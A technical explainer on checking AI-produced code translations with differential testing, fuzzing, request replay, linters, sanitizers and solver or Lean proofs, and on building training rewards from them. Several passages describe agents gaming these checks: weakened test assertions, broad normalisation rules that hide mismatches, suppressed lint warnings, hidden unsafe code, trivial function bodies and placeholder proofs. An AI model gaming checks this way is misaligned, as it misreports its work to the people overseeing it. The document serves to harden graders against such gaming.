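The starting state is everything besides the input that can affect a run, such as files, database contents, the clock and random seeds. If both programs shared a database, the second would start with the first one's changes. Replies from other systems can also affect a run, so a harness can record them once and play them back to both programs in the same order. Each run also needs a time limit, because a bad translation may never finish.

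The harness first normalises both programs' results, removing differences that the contract permits, such as timestamps in log lines. It then compares printed output, exit codes and side effects, including written files and messages to other programs. A translation that prints the right answer but never saves it will pass unless the harness also compares the saved data.

A generated input that exposes a difference is often long and mostly irrelevant. Suppose the two programs disagree on a file that lists 400 times. The harness deletes half the lines and runs both programs again. If they still disagree, it keeps the shorter file; otherwise, it tries deleting other lines. When one line remains, say −86,399, it tries numbers closer to zero. Both programs print −1 for −60, so the harness rejects that change. For −1, the Python program prints −1 and the Rust program prints 0, which makes the rounding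 error easy to recognise.

Each shrunken input still has to be valid. If a shrunken input makes a C source program read past the end of an array, the new mismatch may be unrelated to the original one.

### How a fuzzer chooses inputs

Fuzzing means automatically generating many inputs to test a program. Scrambled bytes can be good enough for a program that reads images, but they almost never form a valid program themselves. *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026) is about Gleam, a language that compiles to both Erlang and JavaScript. The two compiled versions of a program should behave alike, and to test this, a fuzzer has to generate code that follows Gleam's grammar. This technique is called structure-aware fuzzing.

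A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs. It picks one, changes it slightly and runs the program on the result, and the program records which branches it executes. If the new input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Otherwise it discards the input.

This feedback can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. A GIF file may start with the six characters `GIF89a`, and six random bytes match them about once in 281 trillion attempts. Suppose the program checks one character at a time, with a separate branch for each, and the fuzzer replaces one randomly chosen byte per run. Because the fuzzer keeps every input that gets one character further, it needs about 9,200 runs on average. If the program compares all six characters in a single operation, partial matches reach no new branch, so the developer should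 supply a real GIF file to start from.

In differential testing, the harness should collect coverage from both programs. A translation can contain a branch that the source lacks, such as a special case for one test input, and coverage of the source alone would not guide the fuzzer toward it.

Coverage does not help a fuzzer find errors that depend only on an input's value. The `minute` function has no branches, so it runs the same code for every time value in the file. A fuzzer will find the rounding error only if it happens to generate a negative time, and its coverage feedback will not distinguish that input from the others.

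### What a clean fuzzing run can bound

giflib, a C library for GIF images, is a natural subject for fuzzing because attackers can send it malformed files. *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019) describes a project that found two bugs in the C code. One let an attacker crash a program remotely, because an image with a height of zero made the decoder divide by zero. The team also tried structure-aware fuzzing, but it did no better than ordinary coverage guidance.

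Google later used AI to rewrite the library in Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* gives memory-safety vulnerabilities as the reason. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the port was as fast as the original, but that the project showed people still need to oversee AI translations.

The division by zero shows how much the rule of three depends on the source of the inputs. A GIF stores an image's height as a 16-bit number. Suppose a translation goes wrong only when the height is zero, and a fuzzer picks heights uniformly at random. On average, one file in 65,536 would expose the fault, so the translation would pass 50,000 comparisons about 47% of the time. A fuzzer designed to try zero would find the fault almost at once, while a collection of ordinary GIFs might not include any with a height of zero.

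Runtime Verification, which specialises in mathematical proofs about software, fuzzed a Rust version of a parser from Linux's USB camera driver against the C original. The harness compared the results field by field. After one fix, it found no differences in 54,019 runs, which covered 93% of the edges (the jumps from one block of code to the next). The rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 18,000.

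But a coverage-guided fuzzer derives each input from earlier ones, so 54,019 runs may amount to far fewer independent tests. The inputs also don't resemble what real cameras send, so an input that triggers a fault could be common in the fuzzer's runs and absent from real use, or the reverse. The bound applies only to the fields the harness compared, not to speed or memory use.

### Replaying production requests

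If a program is already in use, the developer can take inputs from its users. GitHub's Scientist, a Ruby library the company described in 2016, runs the old and new code on the same request, returns only the old result to the user and records any difference. A harness can also store requests and replay them later to repeat a failed comparison after each fix.

Anthropic checked the Rust version of its Messages API against the existing Python version, while teams of Claude agents found and fixed differences. At one stage, the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests but matched the Python version on only about a quarter of the production inputs compared. An audit also found more than 100 weakened assertions in the tests, so they checked less than the pass rate suggested.

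A test usually checks one or two features, while a comparison of complete responses checks every field at once. If the Rust version formatted one common field wrongly, nearly every response would fail to match, though only a few tests might check that field. The 98% pass rate was therefore a poor guide to what customers would receive, although the 25% match rate doesn't mean that three quarters of the code was wrong.

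If partial credit were based on the share of production requests for which the old and new programs' outputs match, the reward would rise sharply when an agent fixed a common formatting error but barely change when it fixed a billing error that affects one request in 10,000. The developer can group mismatches by cause and give rare but serious ones their own tests.

Replay is harder when a service changes data or calls other systems. Replaying a payment could charge the customer twice, so the harness has to replace the payment system with a stand-in. Services built around a language model are also harder to replay, because the model's output may differ each time for the same request. The harness can compare the requests that the two versions send to the model, then give both versions the same recorded output and compare how they return it.

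An agent can also hide a mismatch by adding a normalisation rule instead of fixing the translation. A rule that ignores a changing request number is harmless, but one that ignores all numbers would hide wrong prices, so the developer should keep these rules out of the agent's control and treat every new one as a change to the definition of "same behaviour".

Anthropic completed the migration. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the new version uses about 70% less processor time per request. After the first week of writing code, Anthropic spent months on testing and human review to make the new version ready for production.

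### Finding inputs for a program without test data

Banks and card companies often cannot replay real transactions, and many of their old COBOL programs have little test data. The American Express study described earlier uses a method that Lingamneni calls the Locksmith Loop. A rule-based converter writes the Java, and stand-ins replace the databases and other systems that the COBOL program calls. Six search algorithms then look for inputs and stand-in replies that reach new branches. One covers every pair of field values, because many COBOL conditions depend on two fields together. Another scores each value and more often picks those that have recently helped reach new branches.

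When two rounds find nothing new, an AI agent proposes the same edit to the COBOL and the Java so that a blocked part of the code can run. The harness keeps the edit only if it increases coverage and the two programs still agree. The agent can also repair the converter when the programs disagree. These edits reach code that input search cannot, but agreement between the edited programs is weaker evidence than agreement between the originals, because the edited programs may enter states that the originals never could.

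In a later study, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) required every test to start at the program's normal entry point. They applied their new method to a COBOL program of 33,429 lines. The search starts from a target branch, such as one taken when stock is lower than the quantity ordered. It finds values that trigger the branch, then works backwards to find what the program's input and the database replies must contain to produce those values. Each candidate test must then reach the branch in a complete run and behave identically when the harness resets everything and runs it again.

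Agents produced 849 such tests, which reached 78.1% of the branches and 95.7% of the paragraphs, COBOL's named blocks of code. The first 50 tests reached 47.8% of the branches, and the last 449 added about ten percentage points. The testing led to 61 lasting repairs to the Java and 8 to the harness and its stand-ins. A reward based on these tests would have rejected correct translations because of mismatches like those behind the 8 harness and stand-in repairs.

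After the repairs, COBOL and Java agreed on all 849 tests. To find out what this agreement was worth, the team planted 450 faults in the Java, one at a time, and repeated the comparison. It detected 47.6% of them. The next table covers only faults in code that at least one test reached:

| Planted fault | Reached | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
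| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 26 |
| Changed comparison operator | 43 | 22 |
| Wrong position of an overlapping field | 19 | 6 |
| Off-by-one table index | 37 | 11 |
| AND swapped with OR | 45 | 13 |
| Wrong sign in a decimal number | 37 | 6 |
| Altered rounding or precision | 35 | 0 |

In the code it reached, the comparison caught all the deleted writes and paragraph calls, but only about two thirds of the deleted assignments and none of the rounding errors. Missing rounding errors is a serious weakness for financial software. Ferenczi and colleagues examined 32 of the undetected faults. Six didn't change the program's behaviour, and the other 26 would have shown up only with inputs that no test reaching the faulty line included. The search targeted branches and rarely tried values near a boundary. Testing amounts just above and below a rounding point would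 probably find more of these faults than running another few hundred tests aimed at new branches.

For 36,362 writes across many output files, the harness checked that both programs wrote a record at the same point but not what the record contained. It also didn't compare the arguments of 44,993 calls to other systems, so a Java program that sent the wrong amount in one of those calls could still pass.

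The normalisation rules could hide other errors. To allow for structural differences between the languages, the harness recorded only the first time each paragraph ran. A Java loop that ran a paragraph three times instead of four would leave the same trace, so the harness could catch the error only if it changed some other result. The tests included only runs that ended successfully, so they didn't check how the Java version behaved when a run failed.

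The final comparison took about 12 minutes, including a little over eight for the Java runs. In a training loop, the harness could record the COBOL results once and reuse them. A GRPO group of eight attempts would still need more than an hour of Java runs, although the developer could run them in parallel.

### Agents that look for disagreements

Search algorithms find inputs by trial and error. A language model can also read both programs, identify a possible difference and write a test for it. *MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) does this one function at a time. A model first compares six aspects of the source and the translation, including control flow, library calls and error handling. A coding agent then writes and runs tests in both languages to check whether these differences are real, and tries to repair the translation if it finds one. Another agent gives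 the final verdict.

The team tested MatchFixAgent on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It reached a verdict on 99.2% of the pairs, compared with 71.6% for existing tools, which often had no test for a function or no way to run its two versions together. MatchFixAgent also repaired 50.6% of the faulty translations, compared with 18.5% for earlier methods.

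On pairs where both MatchFixAgent and the older tools gave a verdict, they disagreed 27.2% of the time, and a manual review found MatchFixAgent right in 60.7% of the disagreements. So even if it was right every time they agreed, about 11% of its verdicts on these pairs were wrong. A reward based on its final verdict would include those errors, but if a test shows the old and new programs giving different results for the same valid input, a developer can rerun it to confirm the difference.

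One of MatchFixAgent's shortcuts would also be risky in training. If two functions have similar enough control flow, it marks that aspect as equivalent without calling the model, and it does the same for data flow. The correct and incorrect versions of `minute` have identical control flow, so a high similarity score is no evidence that the arithmetic matches. The other analyses may still catch the error.

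*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements to improve the written rules that guide a translation agent. Its system, TRAIL, stores rules such as how to turn a C pointer and a length into a Rust slice. A Challenger agent writes a small C program designed to break one of these rules, along with tests of the expected behaviour, and a Translator agent follows the rule to write the Rust version. If the translation fails, a third agent revises the rule. TRAIL keeps the revision only if the Translator then passes the same challenge.

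The Challenger also tests combinations of rules. For example, one rule may keep the zero byte that ends a C string, while another produces a Rust slice that excludes it. Each is right in some programs, so the revised advice has to cover when each applies.

Across 100 projects and three underlying models, TRAIL improved semantic accuracy, which measures correct behaviour, by an average of 15.9% over the strongest competing method. This gain is relative, so a score of 40% would rise to about 46%. Passing the challenge that prompted a revision is weak evidence that the new rule is right in general. Better evidence comes from a test on 20 projects from another benchmark, where Wang and colleagues found that the rules remained useful.

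None of these systems trains the model. TRAIL saves written rules, the Locksmith Loop saves reusable instructions for editing programs, and MatchFixAgent runs an existing coding agent. Their results show how well the methods find or repair errors, but not what happens when a model trains against these methods for thousands of updates.

A developer who builds a reward from such a search should share each discovered input across the whole GRPO group. Suppose four of eight attempts contain the same mistake, which affects 1% of inputs, and the harness gives each attempt its own 100 random inputs. Each faulty attempt then has about a 37% chance of passing. If the harness runs all four on the same combined set of 400 inputs, the chance that they pass falls to about 2%. Sharing also means no attempt earns a higher reward just because it received easier inputs.

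Evidence from security testing suggests using language models and fuzzers together. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two Google tools that search for vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the language-model system BigSleep found 45 and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. Separate experiments put the overlap at roughly 60%, but either figure leaves many bugs that only one method found. These were security bugs in one program, so the proportions may differ for translation errors.

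### When both programs run and the result is still misleading

Programs that use threads or random choices can produce different outputs from the same input. If the order of the output doesn't matter, the harness can sort it. For other variation, it can run the source many times and accept any of the collected results from the target. If the collection is incomplete, the harness may reject a correct translation. A single comparison will also probably miss a timing fault that appears in the target once in 10,000 runs.

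When an input triggers undefined behaviour in the C program, the translation doesn't have to produce the same output. For example, a C program that reads memory before writing to it may print 0 every time on the developer's machine, but the Rust version doesn't have to print 0. The harness should leave such inputs out of the comparison of outputs but still run the Rust version on them. They are often the malformed inputs that prompted the move to a memory-safe program, so a hang or memory error there still matters.

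Fuzzing usually consists of many short runs, so it can also miss faults that take time to develop. A counter may overflow only after four billion requests, and a date error may appear only on 29 February. A harness can reach some of these states directly by changing the clock or by starting both programs with the counter near its limit.

If a translation behaves differently for one particular 64-bit number, random testing will almost never find the difference. Some fuzzers can extract the number from the comparison in the code and try it as an input. But if the program compares a cryptographic hash of its input with a stored value, the fuzzer cannot feasibly recover the input from that value, and someone has to read the code to notice the unexplained check.

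## What compilers, linters and sanitizers add

Differential testing finds a fault only if the harness generates an input that exposes it. A compiler checks the whole translation without running it, and a linter searches it for patterns that often cause problems. Sanitizers check the program only as it runs, but they can report an error even when the output is correct.

None of these tools compares the translation with the source program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, such as memory safety, from properties specific to one program. Compilers and sanitizers check universal properties. All three Rust versions of the earlier `minute` function compile, use only safe code and trigger no sanitizer reports, but two of them are wrong.

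Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes tests of four ways to find program-specific bugs with language models. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that code review rediscovered 11 of 21 known bugs and attempts to prove the code correct rediscovered 8. The proof attempts found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules the code should satisfy. These rules may have pointed the model towards the bugs, but a compiler or sanitizer never receives such rules.

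### What the compiler and linter establish

Rust's type checker ensures that each operation receives a kind of value it can handle. The borrow checker checks references, which let one part of a program use a value that another part owns. A program can have many read-only references to a value or one reference that can change it, but not both at once, and no reference may outlast the value. The compiler rejects a program unless it can show that the program follows these rules, so the rules hold on every run, including runs on untested inputs.

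Safe Rust can still loop forever, leak memory or panic. For example, the compiler doesn't prove that every array index is in range, so it adds a check that stops the program if one isn't.

A mistake in an `unsafe` block can corrupt memory that safe code uses. A successful compile is therefore much weaker evidence of memory safety for C2Rust's output, which contains many `unsafe` blocks, than for a program in safe Rust.

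Clippy, Rust's standard linter, has about 800 rules. In *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026) ran it on Rust versions of seven GNU core utilities, small commands such as `cat` and `tail`. Each utility had a human-written version and three automatic translations. They sorted the warnings into 18 categories and found none under thread safety, panic risks, error handling or compatibility.

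Clippy missed real problems in C2Rust's output, which kept global variables that two threads could change at once. Many of Clippy's rules check for misuse of Rust's own library types, so they miss the same mistake in C-style code with raw pointers. Clippy did flag another function that had a thread-safety problem, but only for missing documentation. GPT-4o, which the team used as a second linter, reported many problems in all four categories where Clippy had found none. A language model's warnings can be false alarms, though, so its counts don't measure real faults.

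One translated function from the study compiles but is wrong. The C original removes a build prefix from a program's name, so `/build/.libs/lt-cat` becomes `cat`. C2SaferRust's version, produced by using a language model to improve C2Rust's output, takes the text after the last slash and checks whether it ends in `/.libs/`. That text contains no slash, so the check always fails and the prefix stays. Tadesse and colleagues discuss the function only as an example of C-like string handling.

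### What sanitizers report

AddressSanitizer places forbidden zones around objects and reports any access to those zones or to recently freed memory. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for undefined operations such as signed overflow. ThreadSanitizer looks for data races, where two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes, and no lock or other synchronization orders the accesses. Miri runs a Rust program in an interpreter and checks each step against Rust's rules, including reference rules that AddressSanitizer does not check.

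| Tool | What a clean result establishes | Runs covered | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and borrow checking | No memory errors or data races in safe code | All | Wrong results, panics, faults in unsafe code |
| Clippy | No match for the enabled rules | None needed | Any fault without a rule |
| AddressSanitizer | No access to forbidden zones or recently freed memory | Those tested | Bad accesses that land in another live object |
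| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | None of the operations it checks for | Those tested | Other undefined behaviour |
| ThreadSanitizer | No data race that it could detect | Those tested | Races on other paths, locked steps in the wrong order |
| Miri | No breach of the Rust rules it models | Those tested, one thread order at a time | Other thread orders, calls to most C libraries |

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer works on C and C++, so in a C-to-Rust project it checks the original C program. By default, it prints many kinds of errors without stopping the program, so a harness that checks only the exit code can miss them.

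A sanitizer can report an error only if a test triggers it. The C function below checks whether a text starts with a minus sign, and the Rust version contains a memory error:

```
int negative(const char *s) { return s[0] == '-'; }    // source, C

fn negative(s: &[u8]) -> bool {                        // target, Rust
    unsafe { *s.get_unchecked(0) == b'-' }
}
```

A C string ends with a zero byte, so even an empty one has a byte to read. A Rust slice stores its length instead, so an empty one has no first byte, and the Rust version reads whatever comes next in memory. That byte is rarely a minus sign, so the function usually returns the right answer, and comparing outputs will probably miss the error even if a test uses an empty input. Miri reports nothing on the inputs `5`, `-3` and `12`, but it reports the bad read when a test uses an empty one.

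Suppose a share p of inputs triggers a memory error, and the tool reports it with probability d each time. The chance of at least one report from n random inputs is:

```
P(report) = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ  ≈  n × p × d    while n × p × d is small
```

If d is 1, this is the same calculation as for ordinary tests, so about 3,000 random inputs give a 95% chance of reporting an error that occurs on one text in 1,000. If the test generator never produces an empty text, p is zero and the sanitizer adds nothing. AddressSanitizer has a lower d than Miri here because it doesn't report the read when the empty slice lies inside a larger buffer, where the next byte is valid memory.

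The program-name function has a similar hidden fault. Its branch for names that are not valid UTF-8 would store a pointer to text that the function frees when it returns. A faulty check makes that branch unreachable. Until somebody fixes the check, no input can trigger the error, so no sanitizer will report it.

### Safe code with security bugs

A security audit of Ubuntu's core utilities shows that security issues can remain in code that passes Rust's checks. Ubuntu now uses uutils, a Rust reimplementation of the GNU utilities. People wrote it by hand, but like a translation agent, they aimed to match an existing program's behaviour. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, hired the security firm Zellic to examine it between December 2025 and March 2026. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues, 73 of them from the first round. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith,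 2026) quotes the summary of that round, which rates seven issues as critical and eleven as high impact.

Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, lists the 44 issues that received public vulnerability numbers. According to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, the borrow checker and Clippy caught none of them. Several were differences from the GNU programs:

- `comm`, which compares two files, replaced bytes that were not valid UTF-8 and so corrupted its output.
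- `chmod -R`, which changes permissions on many files, returned the exit code for the last file only, so it could report success after earlier failures.
- `dd`, which copies data, discarded an error when it failed to shorten a file, so a backup script could treat a damaged copy as complete.
- `kill -1` sent a termination signal to every process the user could reach, whereas the GNU version reads −1 as a signal number and asks which process to signal.

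Differential testing could find these faults if the harness tried the right inputs and compared exit codes and side effects. uutils now runs the GNU test suite on every change. But both would probably miss the largest group of bugs, in which a command uses the same file path twice, for example to delete an old file and then create a new one. Between the two steps, an attacker can put a link at that path and redirect the write to another file. An ordinary test has no attacker, so the two programs behave alike. Ubuntu 26.04 kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of such races.

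The audit found no memory-safety bugs, and corrode claims that the Rust version has shipped none over a period in which GNU fixed several. On Hacker News, a GNU maintainer disputed this and linked to a security advisory. Another commenter replied that the uutils project had fixed that bug before Ubuntu's release. corrode also acknowledges that an audit can miss memory errors. Rust still seems to have prevented a kind of bug that keeps appearing in the C version, such as the buffer overflows recently fixed in `pwd` and `unexpand`.

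### Faults in Rust's own guarantees

Safe Rust's memory-safety guarantee depends on the unsafe code in its standard library. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes several memory-safety bugs that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found there with an AI scanning system. Programs written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them. Bae groups the causes into three kinds of false assumption: that other code will not panic, that user-defined types behave correctly, and that the underlying system does. For example, a library function might move a value in memory and then call the user's code. If that code panics, the clean-up can free the same value twice.

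The compiler also has bugs. Faisal describes a five-line safe program, found by Anthropic's Claude, that takes a reference to an array element and frees the array while still calculating the index. The borrow checker accepts the program, which reads freed memory when it runs. The bug dates from April 2019 and was still open on 3 December 2026, along with around 178 similar issues. Miri reports the error, so running the tests under Miri can catch some errors the compiler misses.

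*What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a different bug, reported in October. The Rust project rates it high priority but says exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. Training could in principle find such code by trial and error, but would reinforce it only if the code raised the score, and reading freed memory seldom does. For most translation rewards, unsafe blocks in the translation are a more likely source of memory errors.

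### How each check fails as a reward

A program that does nothing can easily get a clean result from any of these tools. When Feng and colleagues rewarded only compilation, their model learned to write trivial function bodies. Those functions would also pass AddressSanitizer and Miri, because they access no memory. The other shortcuts below either follow from how the tools work or appeared in code that did not come from a model trained on such a reward.

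The **compiler error count** is a poor measure of progress. The DepTrans reward for compilation is 1 divided by one plus the number of errors, so a program with 40 type errors receives about 0.02. Deleting a bracket can raise the reward to 0.5, because Rust's compiler usually stops at a missing bracket before it checks types, and may then report only one error. Fixing type errors can also lower the reward, because the borrow checker examines a function only after its types are correct and may then report new errors.

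**Lint warnings** disappear if the agent adds an instruction to ignore them. The developer can prevent this by setting the rules to `forbid` on the command line, which turns any attempt to relax them into an error. A raw count of warnings favours short programs, including empty ones, while a count per 1,000 lines favours padding. In the study by Tadesse and colleagues, C2Rust's version of `pwd` had 5,859 lines and the human version had 163. If each had ten warnings, C2Rust's version would score 1.7 per 1,000 lines and the human version 61. Clippy also flagged a human-written comment because its first paragraph was too long, but accepted a much less informative comment.

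**Stricter rules** can encourage an agent to hide errors. corrode recommends turning on warnings for `unwrap()` and `expect()`, which panic when an operation fails. This is good advice for a programmer who will then handle the failure properly, but an agent can silence the warning with `unwrap_or_default()`, which replaces the failed result with a default value, such as zero or an empty string, and continues. A test that triggers a panic will reveal it, but the test may miss the default value unless it also checks the result.

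**Counts of unsafe code** fall when an agent hides the unsafe part. For example, C2SaferRust removed `unsafe` from the signature of a function that checks whether a file name is `.` or `..`, but the function still read through a raw pointer. Safe code could then pass it an invalid pointer without any warning, which made the risk harder to see. An agent could also move unsafe code into a separate package that the count leaves out.

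A sanitizer won't report an error if the agent excludes the faulty function from instrumentation, or if the program exits before it reaches the faulty code. The grader should therefore build the instrumented program itself and require both a clean report and the expected output from every test.

### When to use a gate and when a bonus

A gate sets the whole reward to zero if a check fails. It suits failures that make a translation unacceptable, as long as the check raises few false alarms and the model can sometimes pass. Compilation and the absence of repeatable memory errors on valid inputs are natural gates. A check for unsafe code can also be a gate, but a program that accesses hardware or calls C libraries needs some unsafe code, so the developer should list where the translation may use it. If Miri stops because it does not support an operation, the result is unknown, and the grader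 should use another tool for that test instead of counting a failure.

A weighted bonus suits preferences, such as fewer lint warnings, but adding it to the test score with a small weight offers little protection under GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail the tests and one, which could easily be an empty function, earns a bonus of w for tidy code. As with partial credit for a single test, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels w, so that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001.

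Multiplying the terms avoids this:

```
R = gate × test score × (1 + w × tidiness)
```

The gate is 0 or 1, and the test score and tidiness range from 0 to 1. A program that fails every test now gets no reward for tidiness. If the test score is a pass rate, w must also be small enough that tidiness can't make up for a failed test. With ten tests and w = 0.2, a perfectly tidy program that passes nine gets a reward of 1.08, while an untidy one that passes all ten gets 1. With n tests, w must be below 1/(n − 1) to prevent this, which is about 0.11 for ten tests.

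The cancellation still happens when all eight attempts pass every test. Differences in lint score then determine the whole update, so on easy tasks training strongly rewards gaming the linter. RLOO, which skips that division, would keep the lint score's effect proportional to w. A developer can also leave lint out of the reward and tidy the code afterwards, since Clippy can automatically fix many of its warnings.

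A strict gate can stop training if no attempt passes it, because every reward is then zero. This could happen if a developer bans unsafe code for a model that has learned to write Rust in the style of C2Rust. The developer can instead start with a bonus for fewer unsafe operations, given only to translations that pass every test. Once some attempts in most groups contain no unsafe code, the developer can replace the bonus with the gate.

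## Checking equivalence with a solver

Differential testing compares the source and target programs only on the inputs it tries. An equivalence checker uses logic to compare them on every input, within limits that depend on the tool.

Translation validation checks each translation after it is produced, so it doesn't matter whether a compiler, a person or a model wrote the target program. Proving the translator itself correct would make these checks unnecessary, but this is rarely practical. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) considers such a proof out of reach for LLVM, which has about 2.6 million lines of C++ and is the compiler framework behind Clang and Rust's compiler. A proof for a language model is even less likely.

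### One question for the solver

A validator turns each program into a formula that relates its inputs to its result. It adds the condition that the two results differ, then passes everything to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they include an input on which the programs disagree, and this counterexample shows that the translation is wrong. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the programs agree on every input. The solver can also run out of time or memory, which leaves the answer unknown.

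The earlier `minute` function is small enough to check by hand. Let t be the time in seconds and s the result of the Python source, which rounds t / 60 down. Translation A used Rust's `div_euclid`, and translation B used Rust's `/`, which rounds towards zero. If their results are a and b, the formulas are:

```
source:         60s ≤ t < 60s + 60
translation A:  t = 60a + m,  with 0 ≤ m < 60
translation B:  t = 60b + m,  with −60 < m < 60, and m is 0 or has the sign of t
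```

For translation A, the solver searches for a t where a ≠ s. Since m is at least 0 and less than 60, the formula for A gives 60a ≤ t < 60a + 60. This is the source's condition with a in place of s, and only one whole number can meet it for a given t. So a always equals s, and the solver would report that no disagreement exists for any of the 2⁶⁴ inputs.

For translation B, the same reasoning works when t is zero or more. But when t = −1, B returns 0 (with m = −1), while the source returns −1. The solver would report t = −1, or another negative value that isn't a multiple of 60, as a counterexample. If the contract rules out negative times, the developer adds t ≥ 0 to the question, and the solver can then prove translation B correct as well.

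This proof used algebra on whole numbers. A tool that has to model overflow usually represents each integer as a fixed number of bits, and its solver expands every operation into a circuit of logic gates, which is called bit-blasting. Multiplying or dividing two variables produces a large circuit, which hides the algebra that makes a problem like this one easy.

### What Alive2 proves

Alive2 works on LLVM IR, the intermediate language shared by LLVM-based compilers. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr explain that Alive2 takes a function before and after optimisation and either proves that the new version refines the old one or shows inputs for which it does not. Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's unit tests and found 47 new compiler bugs.

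The tool splits refinement into several smaller checks. For example, the target may trigger undefined behaviour only where the source does, both must return the same value wherever the source's value is well defined, and the target's final memory must refine the source's. The tool also checks that some input satisfies the preconditions. A solver-based reward needs this check too, because if the preconditions contradict each other, no input satisfies them and every target passes.

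Alive2's developers designed it to avoid false alarms. When code uses a feature that Alive2 doesn't support, such as an unknown built-in function, the tool treats that feature as if it could do anything. If a counterexample depends on that assumption, the tool gives no verdict.

Alive2 copies the body of a loop a fixed number of times, so its proof leaves out every run that would need more repetitions. If the limit is eight and the source adds up a list of numbers, a target that adds only the first eight would pass. A model could learn to trigger this false accept. A higher limit makes the formulas larger, but some optimisations need one. If an optimisation merges 32 repetitions into one, the limit has to be 64 to cover two repetitions of the new loop.

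Modeling memory also takes a lot of computation. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that, without other information, a verifier must assume each read or write could touch any live object, which gives the solver many cases to check.

A solver can be too slow even for a short function. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Alive2 to try to prove that (x / y) × y ≤ x for unsigned 32-bit integers. This follows directly from division rounding down, but Alive2 had not proved it after two hours. A proof would also have covered only 32-bit integers, not other widths.

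### A language model with a proof checker

Liao and colleagues built Trivet to overcome these limits. It replaces the solver with a language model and Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step of a proof.

Trivet runs two searches at once. In one, ordinary code writes the refinement theorem and an outline of its proof. The outline splits the problem into cases, automatically completes those where the source's behaviour is undefined, and leaves gaps for the rest. To fill each gap, GPT-5.5, running as an agent, has to prove that both functions return the same value and that the target adds no undefined behaviour. It uses Lean's error messages to correct its mistakes. In the other search, the model proposes a counterexample for Lean to check. Trivet stops when Lean accepts a proof from either search.

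Lean's kernel checks each proof, so a persuasive but wrong argument cannot pass. Trivet also rejects refinement proofs that contain `sorry` or `admit` (Lean's placeholders for unfinished steps), rely on non-standard axioms, or alter the theorem or either program. Each of these would be an easy way to fake a proof, so a reward based on Lean needs the same rules.

Lean can cover any number of loop repetitions by induction. In one of the paper's examples, the source starts with x = ⌊n / a⌋ and q = 0, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It then subtracts b from x and adds 1 to q until x is smaller than b, and returns q. The target returns ⌊n / (a × b)⌋ in a single step. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop:

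```
q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋
```

q counts the subtractions already done and ⌊x / b⌋ counts those still to come. Each repetition raises q by one and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by one, so their sum stays the same. At the end no subtractions remain, so q equals the target's result.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations drawn from LLVM's GitHub repository, with a limit of two hours each:

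| Transformations | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one integer width | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Valid, all permitted widths | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| Invalid, one integer width | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Invalid, general width | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | not compared |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | not compared |

The team chose half of the 30 cases because Alive2 couldn't finish them in its usual ten seconds, so its score of 20 out of 30 doesn't show its success rate on ordinary code. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second per case, while Trivet's median was nearly eight minutes.

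In the one case that Trivet failed to settle, the multiplication x × n replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times. The two differ only when n is 0 and x is poison (LLVM's term for a kind of ill-defined value), because the multiplication still uses x and the loop does not.

Trivet handles only integer code that doesn't access memory, and only one simple form of loop. Its proofs for loop-free code cost about $1.47 each on average, so checking a GRPO group of eight correct attempts would cost about $12. The cost per proof may be reasonable for a final check on an important function, but it is expensive for every attempt in a training run.

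### Crossing from C to Rust

Alive2 and Trivet compare two versions of the same LLVM code. A developer can compile a C function and its Rust translation to LLVM IR, but the results differ much more. Rust may store the fields of a structure in a different order, and the two languages store strings differently. Alive2 also treats any new function call in the target as an error, and Rust code often calls library functions that the C code doesn't call.

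*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) handles such differences with a rule for each common pattern. It makes Rust structures use C's layout, looks inside Rust's `Option` type for the value that C would store as a possibly null pointer, and compares the contents of a `String` or `Vec` with the C array. It then compiles the C and Rust functions to LLVM IR and runs them in KLEE, a tool that executes programs on symbols instead of specific numbers. For example, if a function adds 40 to its argument `cp`, KLEE records the result as `cp + 40`.

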